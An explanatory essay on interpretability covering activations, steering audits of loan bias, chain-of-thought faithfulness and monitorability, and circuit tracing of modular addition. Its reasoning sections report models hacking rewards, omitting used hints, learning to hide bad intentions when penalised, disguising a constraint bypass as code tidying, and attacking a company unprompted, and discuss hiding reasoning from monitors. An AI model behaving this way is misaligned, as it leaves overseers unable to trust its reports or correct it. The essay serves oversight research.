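# Reading the internal computations of AI models that do not think like people

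## What there is to read inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program performs well. A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. They design the training process but not those mechanisms, some of which may have no counterpart in human thought. For example, networks can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do unaided, so such a network may depend on quantities that biologists have no word for.

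Anyone with a copy of a language model can print every number stored in it and every number it computes, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

### From text to the next token

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave invented mortgage applications to Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion adjustable numbers. Each application listed a name, a credit score, an income, a location and the loan details. The model had to reply with one letter, A to approve or B to deny.

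Gemma 3 is a transformer, like most current language models. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers, several thousand long in a model of this size. All later computation operates on these lists. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way to picture this process, in which each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each part of the model reads from and adds to.

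The lists pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in Gemma 3. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It works out a correction and adds it on:

new list = old list + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

Real models also rescale the numbers along the way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the simplified version because it emphasizes that many components add into one shared space, the fact that matters most when analyzing a transformer.

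Attention moves information from one token's list to another's. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head scores the available positions for their relevance to the current one, then copies information from the high-scoring positions into the current token's list. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some heads locate an earlier "A" and others copy the token that came after it, which raises the score for "B". Researchers call this arrangement an induction head.

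The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token's list at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each a small formula that multiplies every number in the list by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a function. In most designs, this function turns negative totals into zero or something close to it. The MLP then multiplies each neuron's result by further weights and sends it back into the stream. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), much of the more abstract processing happens in these layers, while attention moves information between tokens.

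After the last layer, the model converts the final list at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except A and B, so the mortgage decision depended on which of the two scores was higher. They also took their internal measurements at the last position because, in most language models, a position can draw only on the positions before it, so the last one can contain information about the name, the credit score and the income.

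### Numbers without labels

Weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they are the same for every applicant. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes one input, so they change with every application. Weights are roughly like the formulas in a spreadsheet, and activations are like the values that appear in its cells once somebody types in the data.

Running an application of 200 tokens through 48 layers produces tens of millions of activations in the residual stream alone. David Bau, who studies neural network internals at Northeastern University, described the situation to the writer Yascha Mounk as "an embarrassment of data". A neuroscientist can spend five years looking at a handful of neurons in a mouse, Bau said, while a computer scientist can look at billions of neural signals in a few minutes. The hard part is sifting them. Harding (2023) makes the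 same point from philosophy in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, arguing that we can describe every sum a network computes and still learn very little about how it handles higher-level properties, such as whether a noun is singular or a doctor is male.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the missing story. Elhage and colleagues compared the job, in a definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe credit as the field's first explicit one, to that of a programmer who has only the compiled program and wants to recover readable source code. Sharkey and colleagues divide it into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Their standard of success is practical. Someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach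 some other practical goal, such as better control. (Usage is looser than this. Saphra and Wiegreffe found people applying the label to any research that looks inside a model, whether or not it shows what causes what.)

The older way to study a language model is to feed in inputs, record the outputs and look for regularities, without examining the computations in between. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, compare the move from this approach to studying the internals with psychology's shift from behaviourism to cognitive neuroscience. Behavioural testing works on any model, including those whose owners don't release the weights, but different internal procedures can produce the same outputs on every input tried so far and different outputs on the next one.

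A model's behaviour is valuable evidence of how it works. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's odd errors in edge cases help researchers choose between rival accounts of its mechanism, and that the role of an internal part is only clear from what it contributes to the output. Most of what follows depends on the second point.

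### Features as directions

The single neuron is the obvious place to look for meaning, but only some neurons respond to exactly one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that it would be very convenient if every neuron in an image classifier did, firing only for the colour red, say, or a left-facing curve. Many neurons instead respond to several things that look unrelated, and are called polysemantic. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. There is even less reason to expect single numbers in the residual stream to have their own meanings, because nothing in the design singles out one place in the list from any other mixture of places.

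So researchers look for patterns across many numbers at once. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and suppose the pattern (0.6, 0, 0.8) stood for "this applicant is a woman". If we treat the three numbers as coordinates, the pattern is an arrow in space, which is why the field calls it a direction. To find how strongly the concept is present in an activation, multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. Mathematicians call this the dot product. For the activation (2, 1, 3) it comes to

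(2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0) + (3 × 0.8) = 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6

In the activation (4, 5, −3), the first two numbers are larger, but the sum is 2.4 + 0 − 2.4 = 0, so the concept is absent. Nobody could tell this from any one of the three numbers.

Another advantage of directions is that they can be added together. An activation can represent a lot of "woman" and a little of "low income" as the sum of two arrows, each scaled by the strength of its concept. The claim that networks store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues report that there is plenty of experimental evidence for the weak version, which says that some concepts are stored this way, but that the strong version, which says that all of them are, is false for some models.

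A feature is a unit of meaning that a network is thought to represent, usually as a direction. Definitions differ on whether a feature must make sense to people. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Bereska and Gavves deliberately define a feature as a basic unit of the network's representation, whether or not anyone can name it. Their definition is safer for a model that may not think as people do, because the other excludes by definition any feature without a human counterpart. Under either definition, features differ from neurons and attention heads, which are countable parts of the architecture. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls features "hypotheses about variables used by the model".

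### Three features in two dimensions

A list of a thousand numbers has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other. A language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting their directions overlap.

The smallest example has three features, A, B and C, in a list of two numbers. Space them evenly around a circle, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

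A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of these have a dot product of −0.5, where right angles would give zero. So whenever one feature is active, it disturbs the readings of the other two. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call the disturbance interference. A network can remove some of it by setting negative readings to zero:

| Features present | Activation | Readings for A, B, C | After setting negatives to zero |
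|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the clean-up is perfect. When two are present, it keeps the right features but at half their strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as if there were no features. The scheme therefore suits features that seldom occur together. Most concepts are like this, because any given sentence is unrelated to nearly all of them.

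In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks on made-up data to see when this happens and to measure the resulting interference. The network squeezes a long list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx*, then rebuilds an approximation of the original, *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). *W* is a grid of weights whose columns are the feature directions, *b* is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU sets negatives to zero. The table above shows this network with three features, two dimensions and *b* at zero. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list, more heavily for features that the experimenters marked as important. When the features were sparse, meaning absent most of the time, the networks represented more features than *h* had dimensions, but the features interfered with one another.

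Superposition would explain the neuron that responds to cats and cars. In the example, the first number in the list goes up with A and down with either B or C, so someone watching only that number would see it respond to three unrelated things. Superposition would also explain how a model can represent so many features. Bereska and Gavves note that the number of directions almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the length of the list, so a few thousand numbers could hold a huge set of features with only slight interference between any two. Researchers still dispute how far large models work this way.

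### When activity represents something

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in Gemma 3 along which values are high for female applicants and low for male ones. This correlation alone doesn't show that the model represents an applicant's gender, because correlations are easy to find. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) observes, and no mind or purpose needs to be involved.

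Harding takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science: the activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent the property. Harding pairs each condition with an experiment and offers the three as building blocks for a theory, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

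To test whether activations carry information about a property, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information. The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is the drop in uncertainty about *Z* once *h* is known, or *I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*). A probe's average cross-entropy loss can never be smaller than *H*(*Z* | *h*), so a loss far below *H*(*Z*) guarantees that the drop is large.

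To test whether a model uses a piece of information, the experimenter removes it and checks whether the output gets worse. This is hard because the same activations also encode other information. In Harding's example, a model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If the preference vanishes when we remove the information that "man" is singular, the model may have been using that information, or the removal may also have destroyed information about which noun is the subject. A fair test has to remove one property and leave the rest intact, which experimenters can only approximate in practice.

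A representation can be false, whereas a mere trace only carries information, which is always true in the terminology of *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025). A rock and a thermometer both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of showing it, so only the thermometer can get it wrong. Harding imagines a language model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, pushing the activation towards "noun" while changing nothing else should improve the model's verdict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar case in a small network, one part of which tracks whether two faces wear the same expression. When that part registers "same" for two different expressions,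 the mistake helps explain why the network gives the wrong label.

Not all philosophers accept the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition about error, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because each finding then covers less. These are reasonable complaints about a definition, but a reading that could never be false would be little help to someone who wants to know why a model made a mistake.

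Bau covers much of the same ground by asking what a network knows and what it uses. To "know" something here only means having the information somewhere in the activations. Bau's example is a woman who asks a model whether it refused her a loan because of her gender. The model replies that it doesn't know her gender. That reply is very weak evidence, because developers train models not to display gender bias, and a model with that training would give the same answer whether or not it was true. Even if the activations show that the information was present, the model may not have used it, since the information may be, as Bau puts it, "just hanging around".

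Chatbots seem to carry information of this kind. According to Bau, Yida Chen, working with Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, trained probes that could recover a user's gender, education and income level from a model's activations fairly accurately. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a follow-up study in which 19 volunteers used a chatbot with a panel that displayed the model's current guesses about them. The researchers compared the guesses with what the volunteers reported about themselves, in effect checking the representation for error. One version of the panel also let the volunteers change a guess and ask for a new answer.

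### Ablation and steering

The dashboard's last feature is a test of use. Such tests change the model's activations while it runs, without changing the input text. Ablation removes or zeroes part of the activations, and steering adds a direction to them or subtracts one.

The earlier example shows both. The activation (2, 1, 3) had a reading of 3.6 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting 3.6 times the direction leaves (−0.16, 1, 0.12), which has a reading of zero. This removes the concept and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Adding twice the direction to the original activation instead gives (3.2, 1, 4.6), with a reading of 5.6. The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered numbers. If the decision changes, something in those layers depends on that direction. If it does not, the model probably did not use the information at that layer, at least for this decision.

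Neutral text can already have a nonzero reading along the gender direction, so setting the reading to 0 can push the model towards one gender. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) therefore moved each activation to the average reading for neutral text first, then steered in both directions from there. One of their tests used 1,000 loan applicants from a German credit dataset. They first ran an ordinary audit, which labels the same applicant "female" or "male" in the text and compares the outputs, and found a difference of less than 1% in how readily Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, predicted bad credit. When they removed the label and steered the gender direction inside the model instead, they measured an effect of about 5%, with predictions less favourable to men.

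On college admissions and medical questions, most models showed under 1% bias by either method, so steering does not find bias everywhere. When Cyberey and colleagues added strong indirect hints of gender to the text, the results of the ordinary audit moved towards the steering results. This is good evidence that the internal test had detected a bias that real applicants could encounter.

Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study is more dramatic and harder to interpret. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, one typical of Black Americans and one typical of white Americans. Gemma 3 approved 27.13% of the first group and 27.27% of the second. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, and those split almost evenly. But the average difference between the two groups' activations inside the model grew with each layer up to the second-to-last. When the researchers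 multiplied that difference by 40 and added it to applications with white-associated names at layers 18 to 24, almost every approval turned into a denial. Making the opposite change to denied applications with Black-associated names turned far fewer of them into approvals. Steering had little effect on decisions in the late layers, where the difference was largest and easy to see.

Gemma 3 shows hardly any sign of using race on the unaltered applications. The average difference is only about 1% of the size of the activations, so steering with a multiplier of 40 changes an activation by about 40% of its size. Ablation shows what a model does with the information it has, while steering this hard shows what it would do with far more than it ever gets from a name. The flipped decisions therefore don't show that the model was already discriminating.

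It would be just as wrong to dismiss the steering results, because ordinary text can also bring out the dependence on race that steering exposed. Tripathy and Buckmann used a second model to search for instructions that would produce a racial gap in approvals, and it found some that never mention race. The most effective one told the model to favour applicants whose overall presentation, including their name, suggested "social credibility". With that instruction, the model approved 37.6% of applicants with white-associated names and 10% of those with Black-associated names.

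Sean Goedecke's working rule, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, is that researchers should not trust a pattern, however intriguing, until they have boosted or reduced it and seen what happens to the model's behaviour. The mortgage study suggests that they should also report how strongly they had to boost or reduce it.

### The answer, the reasoning and the activations

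Someone who talks about reading a model might mean reading its answer, its written reasoning, or its activations. The answer is the text addressed to the user. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that many current models produce for themselves before they answer. Mounk divides this into the notes that a product shows its users and a private scratchpad behind them, but both are text that people can read without special tools. The activations are the numbers from which the model computes every token of the reasoning and the answer.

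Bau thinks a model's written reasoning gives some insight into its computation and is worth auditing, but should be read with some skepticism because it is another output of the same network. Training that keeps offensive or biased statements out of a model's answers tends to keep them out of its reasoning too, regardless of what the activations contain. In the mortgage study, the model could reply with only one letter, so it gave no reasoning to check, and an auditor who saw only those letters would have passed it.

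## Written reasoning and what it leaves out

A model that can reply only with A or B has to decide in a single pass through its layers. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens long, and reading it is the easiest way to inspect a model. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes monitoring this text as the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its safety training works, but reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less.

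### How training produces a chain of thought

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. As Bau explained to Mounk, the training process strengthens a network's connections when it gets an answer right and weakens them when it gets one wrong, billions of times over. In a common version of the method, the model attempts the same problem several times and a grader scores only the final answers. Each attempt then changes the weights roughly like this:

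change in weights ∝ (score − average score) × (the change that would make the attempt's tokens likelier)

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each success +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts a little more likely, including reasoning that nobody graded or read. Writing down partial results tends to lead to right answers, so the model learns to do it more often. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's models also learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

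So the model writes this text because writing it helps. Nothing in the formula rewards an accurate description of the model's own computation.

### Why the text should be informative

Transformers seem to need written reasoning to solve hard problems. Gemma 3, for example, has 48 layers. Each layer reads what the layers below it have produced, so a result from an upper layer can reach later tokens only at layers higher still. Information can get back to the bottom layer only when the model chooses a token, adds it to the text and reads it in again. A calculation that needs more than 48 steps in sequence therefore can't fit into one pass, however long the prompt is. If the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning, it gets 100 more passes, each of which can build on the token before, and the longest possible sequence grows to 48 × 101 = 4,848 steps.

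Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, calls this limit of transformers "serendipitous" in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the text serves as the model's working memory in long reasoning. Their co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, so this view was close to an industry consensus for a while.

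Developers can also choose not to grade the reasoning. If training rewards only outcomes, Pachocki argues, the chain of thought has no direct incentive to hide a bad objective. OpenAI tried to keep to this rule from the start. When it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly so that nobody would feel pressure to make it presentable. (A lesser motive was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.)

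Early evidence that the approach worked came in 2025 from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They had GPT-4o read the chain of thought of a stronger model, o3-mini, while it wrote code, and look for reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Even though it was the weaker model, GPT-4o could catch far more reward hacking by reading the reasoning than by watching only actions and outputs. The researchers also found that a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions can learn to leave them out and keep misbehaving.

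Both arguments have a gap. A model has to write only the steps that don't fit into one pass, and it may leave something out even when it has no reason to hide it. Pachocki concedes that nothing about this training makes a model write down tendencies that don't depend on the chain of thought.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how much goes unmentioned. Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once as they stood and once with a hint at the answer slipped into the prompt. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Another was a piece of metadata that contained the answer. If the model changed its answer to the hinted option, it had very probably used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned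 this:

faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, 39%. When the hint claimed to come from unauthorised access to the system, which a monitor would especially want to know about, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. More reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

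Korbak thinks results like these overstate the problem. He argues that models are often quite faithful on really difficult tasks, but that researchers have concentrated on tasks that don't need a chain of thought, where a model can "get away with reasoning that's actually just performative". Copying a letter from a hint is one such task. Both models mentioned hints less often on the harder questions, but this need not contradict Korbak, because a hint is just as easy to copy when the question is hard.

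This reply is a good defense of monitors that look for elaborate plots, but it is much less useful to a woman who wants to know whether a model refused her a loan because of her gender. A model doesn't need to reason through a series of steps to act on a bias, so the bias can affect the decision within a single pass, as the hints did.

More recent tests show the same division. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* uses a looser standard than faithfulness. It measures how well a monitor can work out some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model relied on a particular hint, so the result depends on the monitor's ability as well as on what the model writes. By this standard Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. In several tests the difference mostly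 disappeared when the researchers compared chains of the same length. It remained in a set of health questions where material added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers to those questions cited the added material more often than Sol's did, so a monitor would have done better to read the answers than the reasoning.

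The evidence is more reassuring for tasks that do need long reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra reports no sign that the model can conceal complex reasoning inside text about something else, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that take little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the system card, objects to dividing tasks this way, because a task may need a lot of written reasoning without needing any that looks suspicious. For example, somebody plotting a revolution can make good use of a notebook that the secret police will read, by keeping only train times in it.

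### Why OpenAI can rely on the text less

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. One is that models now reason while they talk with people, exchange messages with other AIs and use tools. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between the text they grade and the text they have tried to leave ungraded.

Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Its tests ask a model to follow an arbitrary rule while it reasons, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. Six months later, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, found that Astra followed such rules in 93% of samples, compared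 with 48% for Sol, though Astra's control weakened over longer stretches of reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) traces growing control to reinforcement learning and to training on text written by other models.

Pachocki's remaining reason is that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all. The institute tested this on competition mathematics by estimating the length of problem, in minutes of human work, that a model could solve half the time when it had to answer immediately. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and Sol 3.6, though the institute warned that Astra may have met some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. An outside analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, put Astra's figure at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, the low end of which is still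 about four times Sol's. It stressed that existing problem sets are too short to measure Astra's figure well.

This last trend will be hard to stop, because it comes from the main thing that pretraining is for. Researchers score a pretrained model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the correct next token)

The better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8, for example, would have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's November study found that lower perplexity improves reasoning without written steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled further evidence of a strong correlation between the two and asked all the leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models. A company could stop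 training on its models' chains of thought at any time, but it is much less likely to stop making its models better at prediction.

### The dispute over Astra's design

In the week of Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model as a looped transformer, a design also known as recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token. A looped one sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces the token. If 24 of 48 layers ran three times each, the longest sequence of steps in one pass would grow from 48 to 24 + (3 × 24) = 96, with no extra weights. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The drawback is that the model never writes down what passes from one loop to the next.

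This challenges the argument that hard problems force a model to write, because a model with enough loops could do all its reasoning in activations, which researchers call neuralese. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that investigators could lose a source of evidence. In July 2026 several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to, and their chains of thought were one of the few ways to piece together what had happened.

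*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on that investigation, calling the design possibly the worst single development for AI safety to date. Greenblatt mostly feared what would come next, assuming that Astra itself looped only a little. Another researcher, Alex Mallen, expected that models able to reason privately for any length of time would start using concepts that people fundamentally don't understand. Neuralese would remove the need for a model to put its intermediate results into words, most of which it learned from people, as the chain of thought at least makes it do.

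Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. The 96-step example above would be exactly at that limit if GPT-4 had 48 layers, but OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives no details of its architecture. Pachocki added that the written reasoning was getting harder to rely on for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". His reply about depth satisfied some of the critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, had called the news very bad if true, but now judged the design less bad than he had assumed. Astra still writes a chain of thought, and a modest amount of looping has much the same effect as adding layers. Developers have added layers for years without any outcry.

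It is less clear how much the loops contributed to Astra's decline. The November study lists "some architectural changes" among the things that improve reasoning without written steps. That is compatible with Pachocki's statement if the decline would have happened anyway, as OpenAI maintains. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes OpenAI's claim. It estimates from Astra's general ability that the model should have scored five to nine minutes on the test of unwritten mathematics, not thirty, and suggests that something besides greater intelligence is responsible. The test may have been contaminated, so the dispute remains unsettled. OpenAI could settle it by training otherwise identical models with and without the loops and publishing the comparison.

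Most of the objections were about precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring deteriorate "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not published the limit.

### When the words drift

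Even a complete chain of thought is useful only if people can understand it. Outcome-based training lets a model write in any way that works, and Bau told Mounk that models left to themselves switch between English, Chinese and other languages. They may also invent jargon or give ordinary English words meanings that a reader would miss. Developers counter this by training for readability, which is in tension with the rule against grading the reasoning. A monitor still can't assume that a fluent sentence means what it seems to mean.

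The UK institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. Testers could generally still follow the reasoning, and expected some of the unclear phrases to make sense in context. They also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning gets harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

Reasoning written in plain English can mislead too. In one test, OpenAI gave the models a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly. Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary tidying of the code into modules. OpenAI doesn't consider Astra's wording necessarily deliberate, but a monitor searching for admissions would catch Sol's description more easily.

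Mounk asked Bau whether one model can follow another's written reasoning. Koyena Pal, a doctoral student of Bau's, had tested this by inserting one model's chain of thought into another, as if the second had written it. The recipients tended to follow the stronger models' reasoning and come to similar conclusions. The chains that worked best on other models were also generally easier for people to interpret.

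Bau calls the study preliminary, but it is relevant to the worry about private codes. If a chain of thought helped only the model that wrote it, its words would probably have a special meaning for that model. Pal's results are evidence against this for the models she tested. But they don't show that the original model reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote down. Bau describes the test as a measure of how persuasive a chain of thought is, and a well-argued rationalisation would persuade another model too. Two models trained on similar text might also share conventions that people don't know about.

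### Computation that never becomes words

When a model must write out its steps to complete a task, its chain of thought can show those steps to a monitor. It can also reveal intentions and influences that happen to appear in the text. If the reasoning refers to a hint, the model has almost certainly registered the hint, although it might have chosen the same answer without it. If a step or influence is missing from the text, that is much weaker evidence that it played no part in the computation, and the evidence weakens further as models do more in a single pass. When Claude was asked how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, but its activations showed a different one. Researchers have also found intermediate steps in a model's activations that it never wrote down.

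Better training can make written reasoning more useful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for how much information it carries about the model's own output, much as a probe measures how much information activations carry about a property such as gender. The method uses no monitor during training, so it doesn't train the model to evade one. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. In models whose reasoning had not been altered this way, it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But the reward measures how well a reader can predict the output from the text, not whether the text explains why the model produced it. A chain of thought that stated a decision in its first line and then gave made-up reasons for it would still score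 highly.

Pachocki proposes combining the two kinds of evidence by training monitors on a large scale with direct access to a network's internals as well as its written reasoning. The two would complement each other fairly well. A chain of thought can set out a plan that takes thousands of passes to carry out, which would be very hard to piece together from activations alone. Activations contain whatever the model computed within each pass, including what it didn't write down. In the loan case, a monitor reading only the text would find no mention of the woman's gender. A monitor with access to the activations could look for gender there, but somebody would still have to think of checking for it.

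## Reconstructing how a model does arithmetic

Researchers could tell that Claude had misdescribed its addition because they had already worked out part of how it adds. They did this by tracing a circuit, a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Tracing a circuit is more ambitious than the tests in the loan examples because a researcher has to follow the computation from the input to the answer.

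Arithmetic is a good place to start because each problem has one right answer, researchers can run a model on every problem up to a certain size, and mathematics has precise terms for describing what they find. They can also compare the model's method with the one children learn, which is to add the last digits, carry the one and move left.

### Addition on a clock face

One of the most complete reconstructions is of a tiny one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained only to add two numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 makes 7. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock.

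There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such problems. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a token, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes before 9. It learned to solve the problems by turning numbers into angles.

The 12-hour clock shows why this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 sits at 270° and 7 at 210°. Those angles add up to 480°, and subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 120°, which is the position of 4.

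The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores each number's position on the circle as a cosine and a sine:

cos(2πka/P) and sin(2πka/P)

Here *a* is the number, *P* is the modulus and 2π is a full turn. The frequency *k* is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle before they return to the start. With *k* = 1 and *P* = 12, the number 9 becomes (0, −1) and 7 becomes (−0.87, −0.5). Adding these two points together would not add their angles, but two identities from school trigonometry do the job:

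cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 7 they give

cosine = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5

sine = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

and (−0.5, 0.87) is the point at 120°. In the trained network, the attention heads and the MLP carry out these multiplications.

The network then scores every possible answer *c* by rotating the point on the circle back by the angle of *c* and taking the cosine of the remaining angle. The right answer scores highest because it leaves an angle of zero, where the cosine reaches its maximum of 1. On the 12-hour clock, 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1.

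With 113 numbers around the circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998. The network gets around this by using several frequencies at once and adding up the results:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. A wrong answer may score close to 1 at one frequency, but it scores lower at others. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total, and an answer off by one would score about −2.

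Nobody teaches children to add this way. But every step is ordinary mathematics, so the researchers could recognise the method when they saw it.

### Checking the small network

The first clue was a surprising regularity in the table that converts number tokens into activations. When Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies, they found that almost everything in the table came from six frequencies, five of which mattered later in the network. The attention patterns, neuron activations and output scores also rose and fell in waves.

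Waves alone don't prove that the network adds angles, so the researchers examined the weights connecting the MLP to the output. These weights use almost only ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five frequencies. The cosine and sine of the summed angle explained over 90% of the variation in the activations along those directions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely fitted a simple formula built from waves of a single frequency.

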